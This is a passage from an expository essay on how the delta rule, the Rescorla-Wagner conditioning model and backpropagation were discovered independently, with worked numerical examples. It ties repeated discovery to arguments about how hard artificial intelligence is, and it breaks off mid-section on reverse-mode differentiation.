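# How often engineers independently discovered the learning rules of neural networks, and what that says about their difficulty

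## What is a learning rule, and why ask how hard it was to find?

An artificial neural network is a computing system of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what output the network produces for a given input. A learning rule is a formula for how each weight changes in response to data. Today's language models and image recognisers get their abilities through such rules. Their weights typically start out random and change slightly with each batch of examples, rather than being set by hand.

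Several of these rules were discovered more than once. Engineers published the delta rule in 1960, and psychologists studying animal conditioning arrived at a matching formula twelve years later. People working in control theory, the analysis of rounding errors, political forecasting and psychology each discovered backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all present-day networks. These repeated discoveries might suggest that the rules were easy to find. That possibility matters beyond the history of technology, because a long-running argument about whether engineers can build human-level intelligence depends partly on how hard such discoveries are.

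### One unit and a bag of fruit

A model neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used a smooth S-shaped function, but they noted that any function with a bounded derivative (a slope that never exceeds some limit) would work. The simplest choice is to leave the sum unchanged, which is enough for an example.

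Suppose a unit estimates the price of a bag of fruit from the numbers of apples and pears in it. Its two weights are its current estimates of the price of one apple and of one pear, which start at 0.40 and 0.30. For a bag of one apple and two pears, the unit's output is 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.00. The bag actually costs 2.00, so the error, the difference between the right answer and the output, is 1.00.

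We can find out which guess to change, and by how much, by changing each one slightly and seeing how the error responds. A common measure of the error is half its square, here 0.5. Raising the apple price by 0.01 lowers this measure to about 0.490. Raising the pear price by 0.01 instead lowers it to about 0.480, twice as far, because the bag holds two pears. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, each in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the measure. In symbols, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where E is the measure, ∂E/∂w is its slope with respect to one weight, and ε is a small constant that sets the size of the step.

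With ε at 0.1, the apple price rises by 0.10 and the pear price by 0.20, which brings the estimate for the bag to 1.50. A second step brings the prices to 0.55 and 0.60 and the estimate to 1.75. The error halves each time. But ε must be chosen with care, because at 0.5 the first step would overshoot to 3.50 and leave the estimate further off than it began.

For a unit this simple, the slope depends only on the error and the input, so the learning rule, called the delta rule, changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input.

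The recipe works only if the nudges change the error. In a threshold unit, whose output jumps between two values, small nudges usually don't. Suppose a fruit unit switches from "cheap" to "dear" at a sum of 1.50. Its sum for the bag is 1.00, so it outputs "cheap", but the right answer is "dear". Raising either price by 0.01 changes neither the output nor the error. The slope of the error is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the prices.

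Even with smooth units, the method only makes changes that reduce the error, so it can get stuck at a solution that small changes can't improve, even if a better one exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge this but report that, across many tasks, their networks very rarely got stuck at solutions much worse than the best one. The exceptions they found were networks with just enough connections for the task, and adding a few more provided paths around the poor solutions.

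### Hidden layers and credit assignment

The fruit unit is an easy case because its inputs come straight from the bag and the till supplies the right answer for its output. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986 that it is "relatively easy" to find rules that steadily shrink the error in networks that connect inputs directly to outputs. They already had working rules, so this is weak evidence of how hard the search seemed beforehand. But in their account, the difficulty begins with hidden units.

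A hidden layer is a set of units between input and output for which no one supplies a correct answer. Some tasks require one. For example, no choice of weights lets a single unit take two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and come on when they match and stay off when they differ. When both inputs are 0, the weighted sum is 0 and the unit must be on, so its threshold must be below 0. Either input alone must turn the unit off, so each weight must be negative enough to bring the sum below that threshold. When both inputs are 1, the sum is then even lower, so the unit is off when it should be on. Two hidden units solve the problem if each comes on for one of the two mismatches and suppresses the output.

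Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on a larger version of the same task, detecting whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its middle. The network had two hidden units. No one specified what they should do, and training settled on an arrangement that Rumelhart and colleagues call elegant. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled to zero and left both units off. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows a different total, so only its mirror image could cancel it. Any other row turned on one hidden unit, which shut off the output.

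A learning rule needs some way to adjust the weights that lead into a unit even when no one knows what that unit should have output. Suppose that, in the fruit example, the number of pears now comes from another unit that looks at a photograph of the bag. That unit is hidden, because no one checks its count. If the estimated total is 1.00 too low, raising the pear price from 0.30 to 0.80 would correct it, but so would keeping the price and raising the pear count from 2 to about 5.3. The till receipt is consistent with either correction, and with any number of mixtures of the two.

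Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, takes the term from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and more or less equates learning in networks with credit assignment. He also measures its depth, roughly the number of steps from the earliest adjustable weight to the outcome. The plain fruit unit has a depth of one and the symmetry network a depth of two. He classes problems deeper than ten as "very deep learning".

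Nudging each weight in turn would still work in principle. The symmetry network has only 17 adjustable numbers, so each round would take 17 nudges. A network with billions of weights would need billions of nudges per round, which is far too many to be practical. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

### What a learning rule is not

What a network achieves depends on its architecture, training data, computation and learning rule, though people often credit all of it to "the algorithm". The symmetry experiment is small enough to describe each of these separately. Its architecture, meaning the units and the pattern of connections between them, was six inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its training data were the 64 possible rows of six binary digits, each labelled with the right answer. Training took 1,425 sweeps through those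 rows, or 91,200 presentations. The learning rule was gradient descent, refined by carrying part of each weight change over into the next.

Each ingredient can fail while the others are fine. In the fruit example, gradient descent on that single bag ends with apples at 0.60 and pears at 0.70, which gives the correct total of 2.00. But if apples really cost 0.80 and pears 0.60, the bag also comes to 2.00, and the unit will misprice the next customer's shopping. The rule worked correctly, but one receipt is too little data for any rule to recover the true prices.

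"Hard" is also ambiguous here, because training is a search for a network's weights, while the people who invented the rules were searching for a way to conduct that search. From here on, "hard" refers to inventing the rules. Schmidhuber notes that finding a network that exactly fits a given training set is, in general, NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. That result is about finding weights and has no direct bearing on how long someone needs to think of gradient descent, which can be written on one line.

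A learning rule is also not enough on its own to make a network work well. Schmidhuber dates efficient backpropagation to the 1960s and 1970s, but in the late 1980s researchers were still finding networks with many layers hard to train in practice, and deep networks didn't begin their long run of wins in pattern-recognition contests until 2009. Even if learning rules were easy to find, getting deep networks to work could still have been hard.

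### Why the difficulty matters

Some authors argue that if evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, the problem cannot be very difficult, and clever engineers should solve it before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and animals with brains show that intelligence is possible too. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more formally.

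Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reply that this evidence is subject to a selection effect, because observers exist only where intelligence has evolved. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 ever produces it. Anyone able to ask the question would still live on a planet where evolution had succeeded, just as they would if nearly every planet with life produced intelligence. The fact that humans evolved therefore does not help us tell the two cases apart, at least on one common way of reasoning about such evidence. A rival approach leads to a very different conclusion.

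The filter is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some histories contain anyone to observe them. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, begins with an ordinary selection effect. If a net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, the catch is no guide to the size of the smallest fish in the pond. In an observation selection effect, the evidence is limited instead by the need for an observer to exist. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Bostrom points out that every intelligent species in the cosmos would say that intelligence had evolved on its planet, so asking them all would not help anyone estimate the odds.

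The filter might conceal a hard step, an idea from the physicist Brandon Carter. A hard step is a necessary step whose expected waiting time is longer than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes it more briefly as "against the odds within the allowed time". An improbable event is not a hard step if intelligence could have arisen without it, and neither is a necessary event that was bound to happen soon. Researchers dispute whether life on Earth passed through any hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) do not claim to have refuted Carter, but they propose an alternative with no hard steps, in which humans appeared late because the planet took so long to become habitable for them.

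The definition uses expected time because the time a step actually took can be very misleading. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and only the successes are reported. Even if one lock would take a million years to pick on average, in the successful runs it takes about 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour, roughly as long as a lock that would normally take ten hours. Hanson (1998) argues in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that life's early appearance on Earth therefore does not show that life starts easily.

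Octopuses and crows evolved sophisticated behaviour on branches of the evolutionary tree far from the human one. Shulman and Bostrom count this as real evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals was not extraordinarily hard. But the common ancestor of all these animals already had neurons, and by their account nervous systems evolved only once. They allow that early neurons might "conceal extraordinary design difficulty". They don't claim that this is true, but they find it less far-fetched than the idea that, for example, lucky geology hides a problem for AI designers. If neurons do conceal such a difficulty, their learning rules are an obvious place to look, because a nervous system is not much use unless experience changes its connections in the right way.

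The fossil record cannot settle this, but engineers have also searched for learning rules, and their record is not subject to the same selection effect, because people would exist to ask the question whether or not anyone had ever written down the delta rule. Repeated discovery suggests that a rule was not very hard to find, and biologists already reason in roughly this way about evolution. Mills and colleagues recount that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 separate times, and that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them was "not at all improbable".

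One limit of the comparison is that the engineers may have found a different rule from the one evolution found. Rumelhart and colleagues say that their procedure, in the form they gave it, is not a plausible model of learning in brains. The engineers' record therefore bears most directly on how easily people who go looking can find some adequate learning rule. We can check that against dates, documents and the paths the discoverers took.

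## How did engineers and psychologists arrive at the same learning rule?

The delta rule is the simplest learning rule with more than one discoverer. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, electrical engineers at Stanford, found it because they wanted electronic filters to tune themselves. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner found it while trying to explain why animals sometimes learn almost nothing about a signal that reliably comes before a shock.

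### From squared error to the delta rule

To derive the formula from the fruit unit, let xᵢ be the amount of one kind of fruit in the bag, wᵢ the unit's current estimate of that fruit's price, and d the true cost of the bag. The error e is d minus the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, and the measure to reduce is E = ½e².

If wᵢ rises by a tiny amount, the output rises by xᵢ times that amount, and e falls by just as much. The slope of ½e² with respect to e is e itself. Multiplying the two slopes gives

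∂E/∂wᵢ = e × (−xᵢ) = −e xᵢ

Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, so the minus signs cancel:

Δwᵢ = ε e xᵢ

For the bag of fruit, this gives the same price changes as before, but no one has to nudge anything to get them.

A useful unit must price many different bags, so we want to reduce the average squared error over all of them. The slope of that average is the average of the slopes for the individual bags. Each bag therefore gives a noisy estimate of the slope we want, too high for some bags and too low for others but right on average. If the steps are small, most of the noise cancels out over many bags, so the unit can adjust its weights after each bag without storing the bag.

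Two features of the formula matter for the comparison with animals. All the weights share one error, which depends on the whole sum. A weight does not change when its input is zero.

Engineers usually call the rule LMS, for least mean squares. Its other common name is the Widrow-Hoff delta rule (Widrow and Lehr, 1990, *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*).

### An afternoon in 1959

In 1956 Widrow spent a week at the Dartmouth workshop, the founding meeting of artificial intelligence, and left excited about building a machine that could think. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bernard Widrow* (2013), he recalled spending about six months "thinking about thinking". He decided that a brain-like machine was about 25 years away, and that no young academic could go that long without results. So he looked for something smaller that could learn, and chose a filter.

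A filter of this kind works like the fruit unit, with the last few measurements of a signal in place of apples and pears. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already worked out which weights give the smallest average squared error when the engineer knows the signal's statistics beforehand. Widrow wanted the filter to find good weights from experience. While still at MIT, he got such a filter working in simulation on an IBM 701 computer.

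He later described his methods from this period as "very crude". He moved one weight up and down, checked which direction improved performance, adjusted the weight that way, and went on to the next.

In 1959 Widrow moved to Stanford, where a colleague sent him a graduate student who had not yet found a research topic. The student, Hoff, later helped to invent the microprocessor. At their first meeting Widrow explained filters that learn, and by his account the LMS rule came out of the conversation. About half an hour later Hoff had it running on an analog computer. They then designed a version small enough for a desk, bought the parts in Palo Alto the next day, and built the machine that weekend. The catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Widrow, Bernard oral history* gives the date as autumn 1959.

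Widrow told this story 54 years after the event, and people polish stories they tell often, so the half hour may not be accurate. But documents from the time fit the story's outline. Widrow had published a statistical theory of adaptive systems in 1959, before the new rule appeared. Widrow and Hoff's *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, a technical report dated 30 June 1960, summarises that theory and then introduces the new method.

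Widrow used to measure a slope by shifting a weight a fixed amount in each direction and comparing the average squared errors. With 17 weights and averages taken over ten examples, one round of adjustments needs 17 × 2 × 10 = 340 readings of the error. The new rule can adjust every weight after one reading.

Widrow and Hoff derived the rule by writing out the squared error for a single example and differentiating it with respect to each weight. Each slope was −2 times the error times that weight's input. They pointed out that an engineer could therefore obtain the slopes without squaring, averaging or differentiating.

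Widrow was a strong engineer, yet he spent years nudging weights before doing one line of calculus, probably largely because of how he had set up the problem. In the older theory, he imagined an engineer watching a meter that displays the mean squared error and adjusting the weights until the reading reaches its lowest point. With only a meter to go on, an engineer can do little but nudge the weights. Finding the shortcut requires a willingness to act on the error from a single example, which looks like a much worse guide than an average.

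Widrow's search was not long, whether we count only the last step, which took one conversation, or the whole period after he came home from Dartmouth, which was about three years. He spent part of those years teaching and writing papers on another subject. He also started with much of what he needed, since Wiener had supplied the quantity to minimise and gradient methods were standard tools.

### A learning machine the size of a lunch pail

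Widrow and Hoff named their machine ADALINE, for "adaptive linear". It had 16 toggle switches in a four-by-four grid, which an operator could set to form a crude letter. Each switch fed the unit either +1 or −1. A seventeenth input was always +1, so its weight set the unit's threshold. Knobs on variable resistors set the weights, and one more switch set the correct output.

An operator applied the learning rule by hand. They set a pattern and its correct answer, then read the error from a meter. They turned each of the 17 knobs in whichever direction reduced the error, far enough to remove one-seventeenth of it. After the last knob, the error for that pattern was zero. Adjusting the knobs for the next pattern usually brought back a little of the first one's error, so the operator cycled through the patterns until the errors stayed small. Widrow and Hoff noted that the routine "requires no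 thought on the part of the operator".

ADALINE was a threshold unit whose final output was +1 or −1, which would normally rule out gradient descent. Widrow and Hoff avoided the problem by measuring the error before the threshold, as the difference between the right answer and the raw sum. They argued that if these differences follow a bell curve, the weights that minimise their average square also minimise the number of wrong final answers. With this measure of error, the rule oddly "corrects" a unit whose sum is 3 when the right answer is +1, although its final answer is already right. The method also needs a right answer to compare with each unit's sum, which is not available for hidden units, and Widrow's group did not find a way to train several layers at once.

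In one experiment the machine learned to sort six clean patterns of the letters T, G and F into three categories. With every weight starting at zero, the operator trained it on the patterns in random order until the needle pointed to 60 for a T, 0 for a G and −60 for an F. Widrow and Hoff had calculated that the error should shrink by a factor of about 2.7 for every 17 patterns shown, and they offered the learning curve as confirmation.

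They also tested how well the machine classified patterns it had not seen. They made 100 noisy letters on a three-by-three grid by flipping a tenth of the squares in an X, T, C or J. The best weights they could find, after slow training on all 100, still misclassified 12. They then reset the weights, trained on only ten letters chosen at random, and tested on the full set. Over four attempts the machine made 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors, on average about 92% more than the best weights did. Their theory predicted 100% more, so the result was close, though four attempts is a small test. They also used the theory to derive a rule of thumb that a machine needs several times as many training patterns as each pattern has inputs.

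Hoff soon suggested replacing the knobs with copper-plated resistors. Each weight would be stored as the thickness of the copper, which an electric current could increase or reduce. Widrow took an ohmmeter to the Stanford bookstore to find pencil leads that could serve as the resistors. The ones he chose measured nine ohms bare and about a quarter of an ohm after plating, and the first version without knobs used them to store its weights.

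### The same step in older mathematics

For a unit that only adds up its weighted inputs, each training example is a linear equation whose unknowns are the weights. The bag of fruit, for example, gives the equation apple price + 2 × pear price = 2.00. In 1937 the Polish mathematician Stefan Kaczmarz published a method for solving many such equations together. It starts with any guess, takes the equations one at a time, and moves the guess by the shortest distance needed to satisfy the current equation.

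That shortest move changes each unknown in proportion to its coefficient. In the notation used above, it is

Δwᵢ = e xᵢ / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

which is the delta rule with a particular step size. For the bag of fruit the bottom line is 1² + 2² = 5, so an error of 1.00 raises the apple price by 0.20 and the pear price by 0.40. The guesses go straight to 0.60 and 0.70, where gradient descent would otherwise arrive after many small steps. In ADALINE all 17 inputs are +1 or −1, so the bottom line is always 17, and each weight changes by one-seventeenth of the error. The routine that the operator carried out at Stanford was exactly Kaczmarz's step, 22 years later.

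Learning from noisy slopes also had a precedent. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro described a way to find the point at which a quantity reaches a target value when every measurement of it is noisy. Their method takes a measurement, steps in proportion to how far it missed the target, and shrinks the steps over time at a suitable rate. The delta rule does this for the slope of the average squared error, with a target of zero and each example giving one noisy measurement.

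Widrow and Hoff kept their step size constant, so their weights never quite settled. They calculated that if the operator removes the whole error each time, the mean squared error stays about 50% above the lowest possible value. By their formula, removing only half the error each time cuts the excess to 25% but makes learning take twice as long.

*Adaptive Switching Circuits* cites neither Kaczmarz nor Robbins and Monro among its 18 references. That suggests an independent discovery, though a short reference list is weak evidence of what Widrow and Hoff had read or heard. They credited "numerical analysts" with the general gradient methods. They added the use of the step as a way for a machine to learn, and a theory of how many examples the machine needs. Their discovery was therefore smaller than the half-hour story suggests, but it is another instance of someone writing down this step.

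### Why rats ignored a light

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal repeatedly encounters a cue, such as a tone, followed by an outcome that matters to it, such as food or a shock. After enough pairings, it responds to the cue alone. By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists had many learning curves from such experiments, most of which rose quickly and then flattened out.

In the early 1950s the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller described these curves with simple linear formulas. On each trial, the strength of a response moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards its maximum. With a fraction of 0.2 and a maximum of 1, the strength goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, and reaches 0.893 after ten trials. This is already learning from error, since the remaining distance is the gap between the current strength and the outcome. But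 if we apply the formula to several cues, the strength of each cue changes according to its own gap, regardless of the strengths of the others.

Leon Kamin's experiments in the late 1960s showed that pairing a signal with a shock is not always enough to make an animal fear the signal. His rats pressed a lever for food and stopped pressing when they were afraid. One group had 16 trials in which a noise came before a shock, then 8 trials in which the noise and a light came together before the shock. A control group had only the 8 combined trials. Kamin then tested both groups with the light alone. He scored fear from 0.5, for a rat that pressed as usual, to 0, for a rat that stopped completely. The control rats scored 0.05, which meant they were very afraid of the light. The rats with earlier noise training scored 0.45 and hardly reacted.

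Both groups had experienced the light before a shock eight times, so the number of pairings cannot explain the difference. Psychologists call the effect blocking, because the first cue blocks learning about the second. Kamin's explanation, as Pearce and Hall (1980) describe it, was that an outcome stops being effective when a cue already fully associated with it is present, so the rat learns nothing new from a shock that the noise already predicts.

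Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, put this idea into a formula:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on a trial. The rate αᵢ depends on how noticeable the cue is, and the rate β depends on the outcome. The decisive difference from Bush and Mosteller's rule is that all the cues on a trial share one error, calculated from their summed strength, so a cue gains little strength when the other cues already predict the outcome.

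We can see blocking by setting the combined learning rate, αᵢ times β, to 0.2 and λ to 1. Cue A alone reaches 0.893 after ten trials, just as in the older model, because the two formulas agree when there is only one cue. When we add cue B, the pair predicts 0.893, so the error is only 0.107 and each cue gains 0.021 on the first combined trial. The error then shrinks by 40% on each trial because both cues reduce it. The two cues split the original 0.107 equally, so B never exceeds about 0.054.

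In a control group trained on both cues from the start, the first error is 1 and each cue gains 0.2. The next error is 0.6, so each gains another 0.12. Each cue ends up at 0.5, about nine times as strong as the blocked cue. If each cue had its own error, as in the older model, B would reach 0.893 in both groups after ten combined trials, and there would be no blocking.

The shared error also fits a stranger result. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes an experiment by Rescorla in which animals first learn about two cues separately and then encounter them together, followed by the usual single outcome. Their response to each cue gets weaker, although they have had more pairings than animals that skipped this second stage. In the formula, two cues at full strength predict an outcome of 2, but only 1 arrives, so the error is −1. At a rate of 0.2, each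 cue drops from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.68, and eventually to 0.5. This is better evidence than blocking that the predictions are summed. A rat might ignore a redundant light for many reasons, but it's hard to think of another simple reason why extra shocks should make it less afraid.

### Did the psychologists know about LMS?

Widrow and Hoff could not have borrowed their rule from a model that appeared twelve years later, and they cite no conditioning experiments. The rule came from Wiener's filters and from calculus. Biology influenced them in a general way. Widrow said he was inspired by the idea that connections between nerve cells might change with experience, which was still controversial at the time.

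Rescorla and Wagner could have borrowed their rule from LMS, which had been in the engineering literature since 1960. The evidence that they didn't is circumstantial but fairly good. Their formula differs by one change from the linear models psychologists already used, and Kamin's results directly suggest that change. It also has separate learning rates for cues and outcomes, which make sense for rats but have no counterpart in LMS.

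The later history also suggests that the psychologists found the rule independently. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the match in a 1981 paper. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) calls the psychologists' model "nearly identical" to the engineers' algorithm. If Rescorla and Wagner had openly taken the formula from engineering, no one would have needed to point out the match nine years later, in 1981. Unacknowledged influence, through a colleague or a half-remembered talk, is harder to rule out, but the history can be explained without it.

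### The two equations side by side

With the error written out in full, the delta rule is Δwᵢ = ε (d − Σwx) xᵢ, and the Rescorla-Wagner model is ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV). The symbols correspond as follows.

| Delta rule | Rescorla-Wagner model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| wᵢ | Vᵢ | what the system has learned about one input or cue |
| xᵢ | 1 if the cue is present, 0 if it is absent | the input on this occasion |
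| d | λ | what actually happened |
| Σwx | ΣV, over the cues present | the prediction |
| d − Σwx | λ − ΣV | the shared error |
| ε | αᵢβ | the size of the step |

The model has no separate symbol for the input because it leaves out absent cues. The delta rule has the same effect if we set the inputs for absent cues to zero, since a zero input adds nothing to the sum and its weight doesn't change.

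The separate rate for each cue is mostly a difference in notation. Suppose a dim light has an α of 0.25 and a loud noise has an α of 1. We can feed the light into the delta rule as an input of 0.5 instead of 1. This halves both the change in the light's weight and the amount that weight adds to the prediction. The light's contribution therefore grows a quarter as fast as the noise's, as in the psychologists' version. In general, an input equal to the square root of α gives the same result as a separate rate.

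Learning rates that depend on the outcome change the result. Suppose a cue comes before a shock half the time. With a single small rate, the cue's strength V hovers around 0.5, the true average. If β makes the rate 0.2 on trials with a shock and 0.1 on trials without one, gains and losses balance when 0.2 × (1 − V) equals 0.1 × V, at a V of about 0.67. The animal then expects more shocks than it gets. The rule still performs a kind of gradient descent, but on an error measure that weights errors on shock trials twice as heavily as errors on trials without a shock.

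The two versions also treat time differently. A filter runs continuously, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner model updates each strength once per trial. Sutton and Barto point out that the model therefore can't predict how the interval between cue and outcome affects learning, although experimenters know the effect is strong. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind Sutton and Barto's own model, extended the rule to prediction over time by learning from how the prediction changes from one moment to the next.

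Sutton and Barto thought the match was unsurprising because the engineers and the animals faced similar demands. The derivation partly supports them, since anyone who predicts a number from a weighted sum and tries to reduce the squared error one example at a time will get the delta rule after a line of calculus.

But people with similar demands also came up with other rules. In the mid-1960s Robert Lucky at Bell Labs, who needed self-adjusting filters for modems, developed an algorithm that Widrow considered inferior to LMS, and engineers there later adopted LMS. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron rule, which Widrow and Lehr also date to 1960, changes the weights only when the final answer is wrong. The demands seem to have narrowed the choice to a small family of error-correcting rules, but not to a single rule. It was easy to find one of these rules, and engineers could then compare them and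 keep the best.

### Do animals use the rule?

If nervous systems use the delta rule, evolution arrived at it by blind search long before anyone at Stanford did, and that counts as another discovery. The psychologists would then have been describing a rule that evolution had produced more than inventing their own, because they shaped their formula to fit what animals do.

Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications of the model in areas including verbal learning, social psychology and people's judgements of correlation, and conclude that few models in experimental psychology have been as influential. However, a model can be useful for decades without describing what any animal computes, and this one wrongly predicts the results of some well-known experiments.

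In one of them, a tone sounds many times with nothing after it, and animals later take longer to learn that it signals food. In the model, the tone starts with a strength of 0 and nothing follows it, so the error is 0 and the animals should learn nothing from those early trials. But they do learn something, perhaps that the tone isn't worth attending to.

Reversing the order of Kamin's two stages causes a different problem for the model. An animal trained on cues A and B together, then on A alone, responds less to B afterwards, as if it had inferred that A was responsible. The model can't reproduce this because B is absent during the second stage, and the weights of absent cues don't change. ADALINE's coding can produce the drop because a switch in the off position feeds in −1 rather than 0, so its weight still changes. Suppose that A and B both have weights of 0.5 after the first stage,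 and ignore the threshold. When A appears alone, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the error is 1. At a learning rate of 0.2, A's weight rises to 0.7 and B's falls to 0.3. The same rule can therefore make different predictions about an experiment depending on how it codes an absent cue.

Ralph Miller, Robert Barnet and Nicholas Grahame collected many such failures in a 1995 review. One involves cues that signal the absence of an outcome. The model gives such a cue a negative strength, say −0.5. If the cue then appears alone and nothing follows, the animal has predicted −0.5 and received 0, so the error is positive and the strength should rise towards zero, but in experiments these cues keep their power. Learned responses that have faded also tend to return after a rest, although nothing in the formula could bring them back.

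Even blocking is less reliable than its fame suggests. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rodents in which they failed to find it, and suggested that journals might have published the successes and not the failures. Fabian Soto replied that current theories of conditioning already predict weak or absent blocking in some circumstances, for instance when the animal perceives the two cues as similar. This defence is reasonable, because if a light and a noise have something in common, some of what the animal learned about the noise carries over to the light, which then looks less blocked than it is. But the more ways a theory has to explain a missing effect, the less we learn when the effect appears. Blocking may still be real, but a textbook demonstration of it is a poor basis for claiming that every animal runs a particular equation.

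Even perfectly reliable blocking would not identify the mechanism, because the two broad explanations that Pearce and Hall describe both predict that the rat will ignore the light. In one, which includes the Rescorla-Wagner model, an outcome stops producing learning once the animal expects it. In the other, the cue becomes less effective, for example because the animal stops attending to a light that adds no new information.

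*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes another candidate rule, in which the animal tracks how uncertain it is about each strength and how those uncertainties are linked. After training on A and B together, the animal knows that their strengths add up to about 1, but not how the total is divided. If A alone then turns out to be worth 1, the animal can infer that B is worth little. Tracking uncertainty also explains why exposure to a tone with no outcome slows later learning, because the animal has become confident that the tone means nothing. If the uncertainties are equal and unlinked, the update has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner formula, except that the learning rate changes over time. An animal using this rule could therefore behave much like one using the Rescorla-Wagner rule in some experiments and differently in others.

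Evidence from inside the brain is more direct. The same textbook attributes the error signal for learning about reward to dopamine, a chemical messenger, acting in brain structures called the basal ganglia. This supports the broad idea that brains learn from prediction errors, but does not show which formula in the family they use.

Experiments on invertebrates bear on whether error correction evolved more than once. Researchers have reported blocking in slugs and crickets, while studies of honeybees have produced conflicting results. Even if the positive reports are right, blocking in crickets and rats may count as only one discovery, because insects and rats inherited their neurons from a common ancestor that may already have learned from a shared error and passed the ability to both. To count two, biologists would need to show that the ancestor lacked the ability, but it lived more than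 500 million years ago, so no one can test it for blocking.

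## What exactly had to be discovered to get backpropagation?

The delta rule can train a unit only if someone supplies that unit's correct output, so it can't train a hidden layer. Backpropagation solves this by calculating an error signal for each hidden unit from the error signals of the units it feeds into. It then changes every weight by the same formula as the delta rule.

### One update, worked by hand

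Suppose the fruit stall starts giving discounts that depend on the mix of fruit in the bag. Fixed prices per apple and per pear no longer fit every bag, so we put two hidden units between the fruit counts and the estimated price. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum z of the counts and passes it through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The output unit just takes a weighted sum of the two results. The starting weights are as follows.

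| | Weight from apples | Weight from pears | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 0.4 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Hidden unit B | −0.6 | 0.3 | −1 |

The bag again holds one apple and two pears and costs 2.00. In the forward pass, A's sum is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and B's is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. The S-shaped function turns a sum of 0 into 0.5, so the estimate is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.00 and the error is 1.00.

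We know the right answer for the output unit, so we can apply the delta rule there, using the hidden units' outputs as the inputs. If ε is 0.1, both of the output unit's weights rise by 0.1 × 1.00 × 0.5 = 0.05.

To find hidden unit A's error signal, we first calculate how much a small rise in A's sum would change the estimate. The S-shaped function has a slope of 0.25 at this point, so A's output would rise by a quarter as much as its sum, and the weight of 3 would triple that effect. The estimate would therefore rise by 0.75 times the change in the sum. Multiplying 0.75 by the error of 1.00 gives A an error signal of 0.75. The same calculation for B gives 0.25 × (−1) × 1.00 = −0.25. B's signal is negative because B lowers the estimate, so its sum should fall.

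We can now apply the delta rule to the hidden units, treating these signals as their errors. A's apple weight rises by 0.1 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.075 and its pear weight by 0.1 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.15. B's weights fall by 0.025 and 0.05. With all six weights updated, the estimate for the bag is 1.36, so the error has dropped from 1.00 to 0.64.

We can confirm the result by changing one weight slightly. If we raise A's original pear weight by 0.01 and leave everything else alone, half the squared error falls from 0.5 to about 0.485, a slope of −1.5. Backpropagation gives the same slope, −0.75 × 2 = −1.5.

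Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer account that they also published in 1986, sum up the method in three equations. If δ is a unit's error signal, f′ the slope of its function at its current sum, d the right answer, and y the network's output, then

- for an output unit, δ = f′ × (d − y)
- for a hidden unit j, δⱼ = f′ × Σ wₖⱼ δₖ, where the sum runs over every unit k that receives j's output
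- for any weight, Δwⱼᵢ = ε δⱼ oᵢ, where oᵢ is the number arriving along that connection

The output unit in the fruit network only adds, so its slope is 1 and we can leave it out. The same equations work for a network with more hidden layers. We start at the output and apply the second equation to one layer after another.

If A and B had started with identical weights, they would have received identical signals after every bag and stayed identical, making them no more useful than a single unit. Rumelhart and colleagues avoid this by starting with small random weights.

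The signals also don't show which weight was really at fault, only which mixture of small changes reduces the error fastest.

### Any calculation as a graph

The derivation never uses the units' resemblance to nerve cells. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) describes the general method, the reverse mode, which works on any calculation made of simple differentiable steps. We draw each number in the calculation as a node, with arrows to its successors, the numbers computed directly from it. Griewank's small example has two inputs and three steps, which the table below fills in with ordinary arithmetic.

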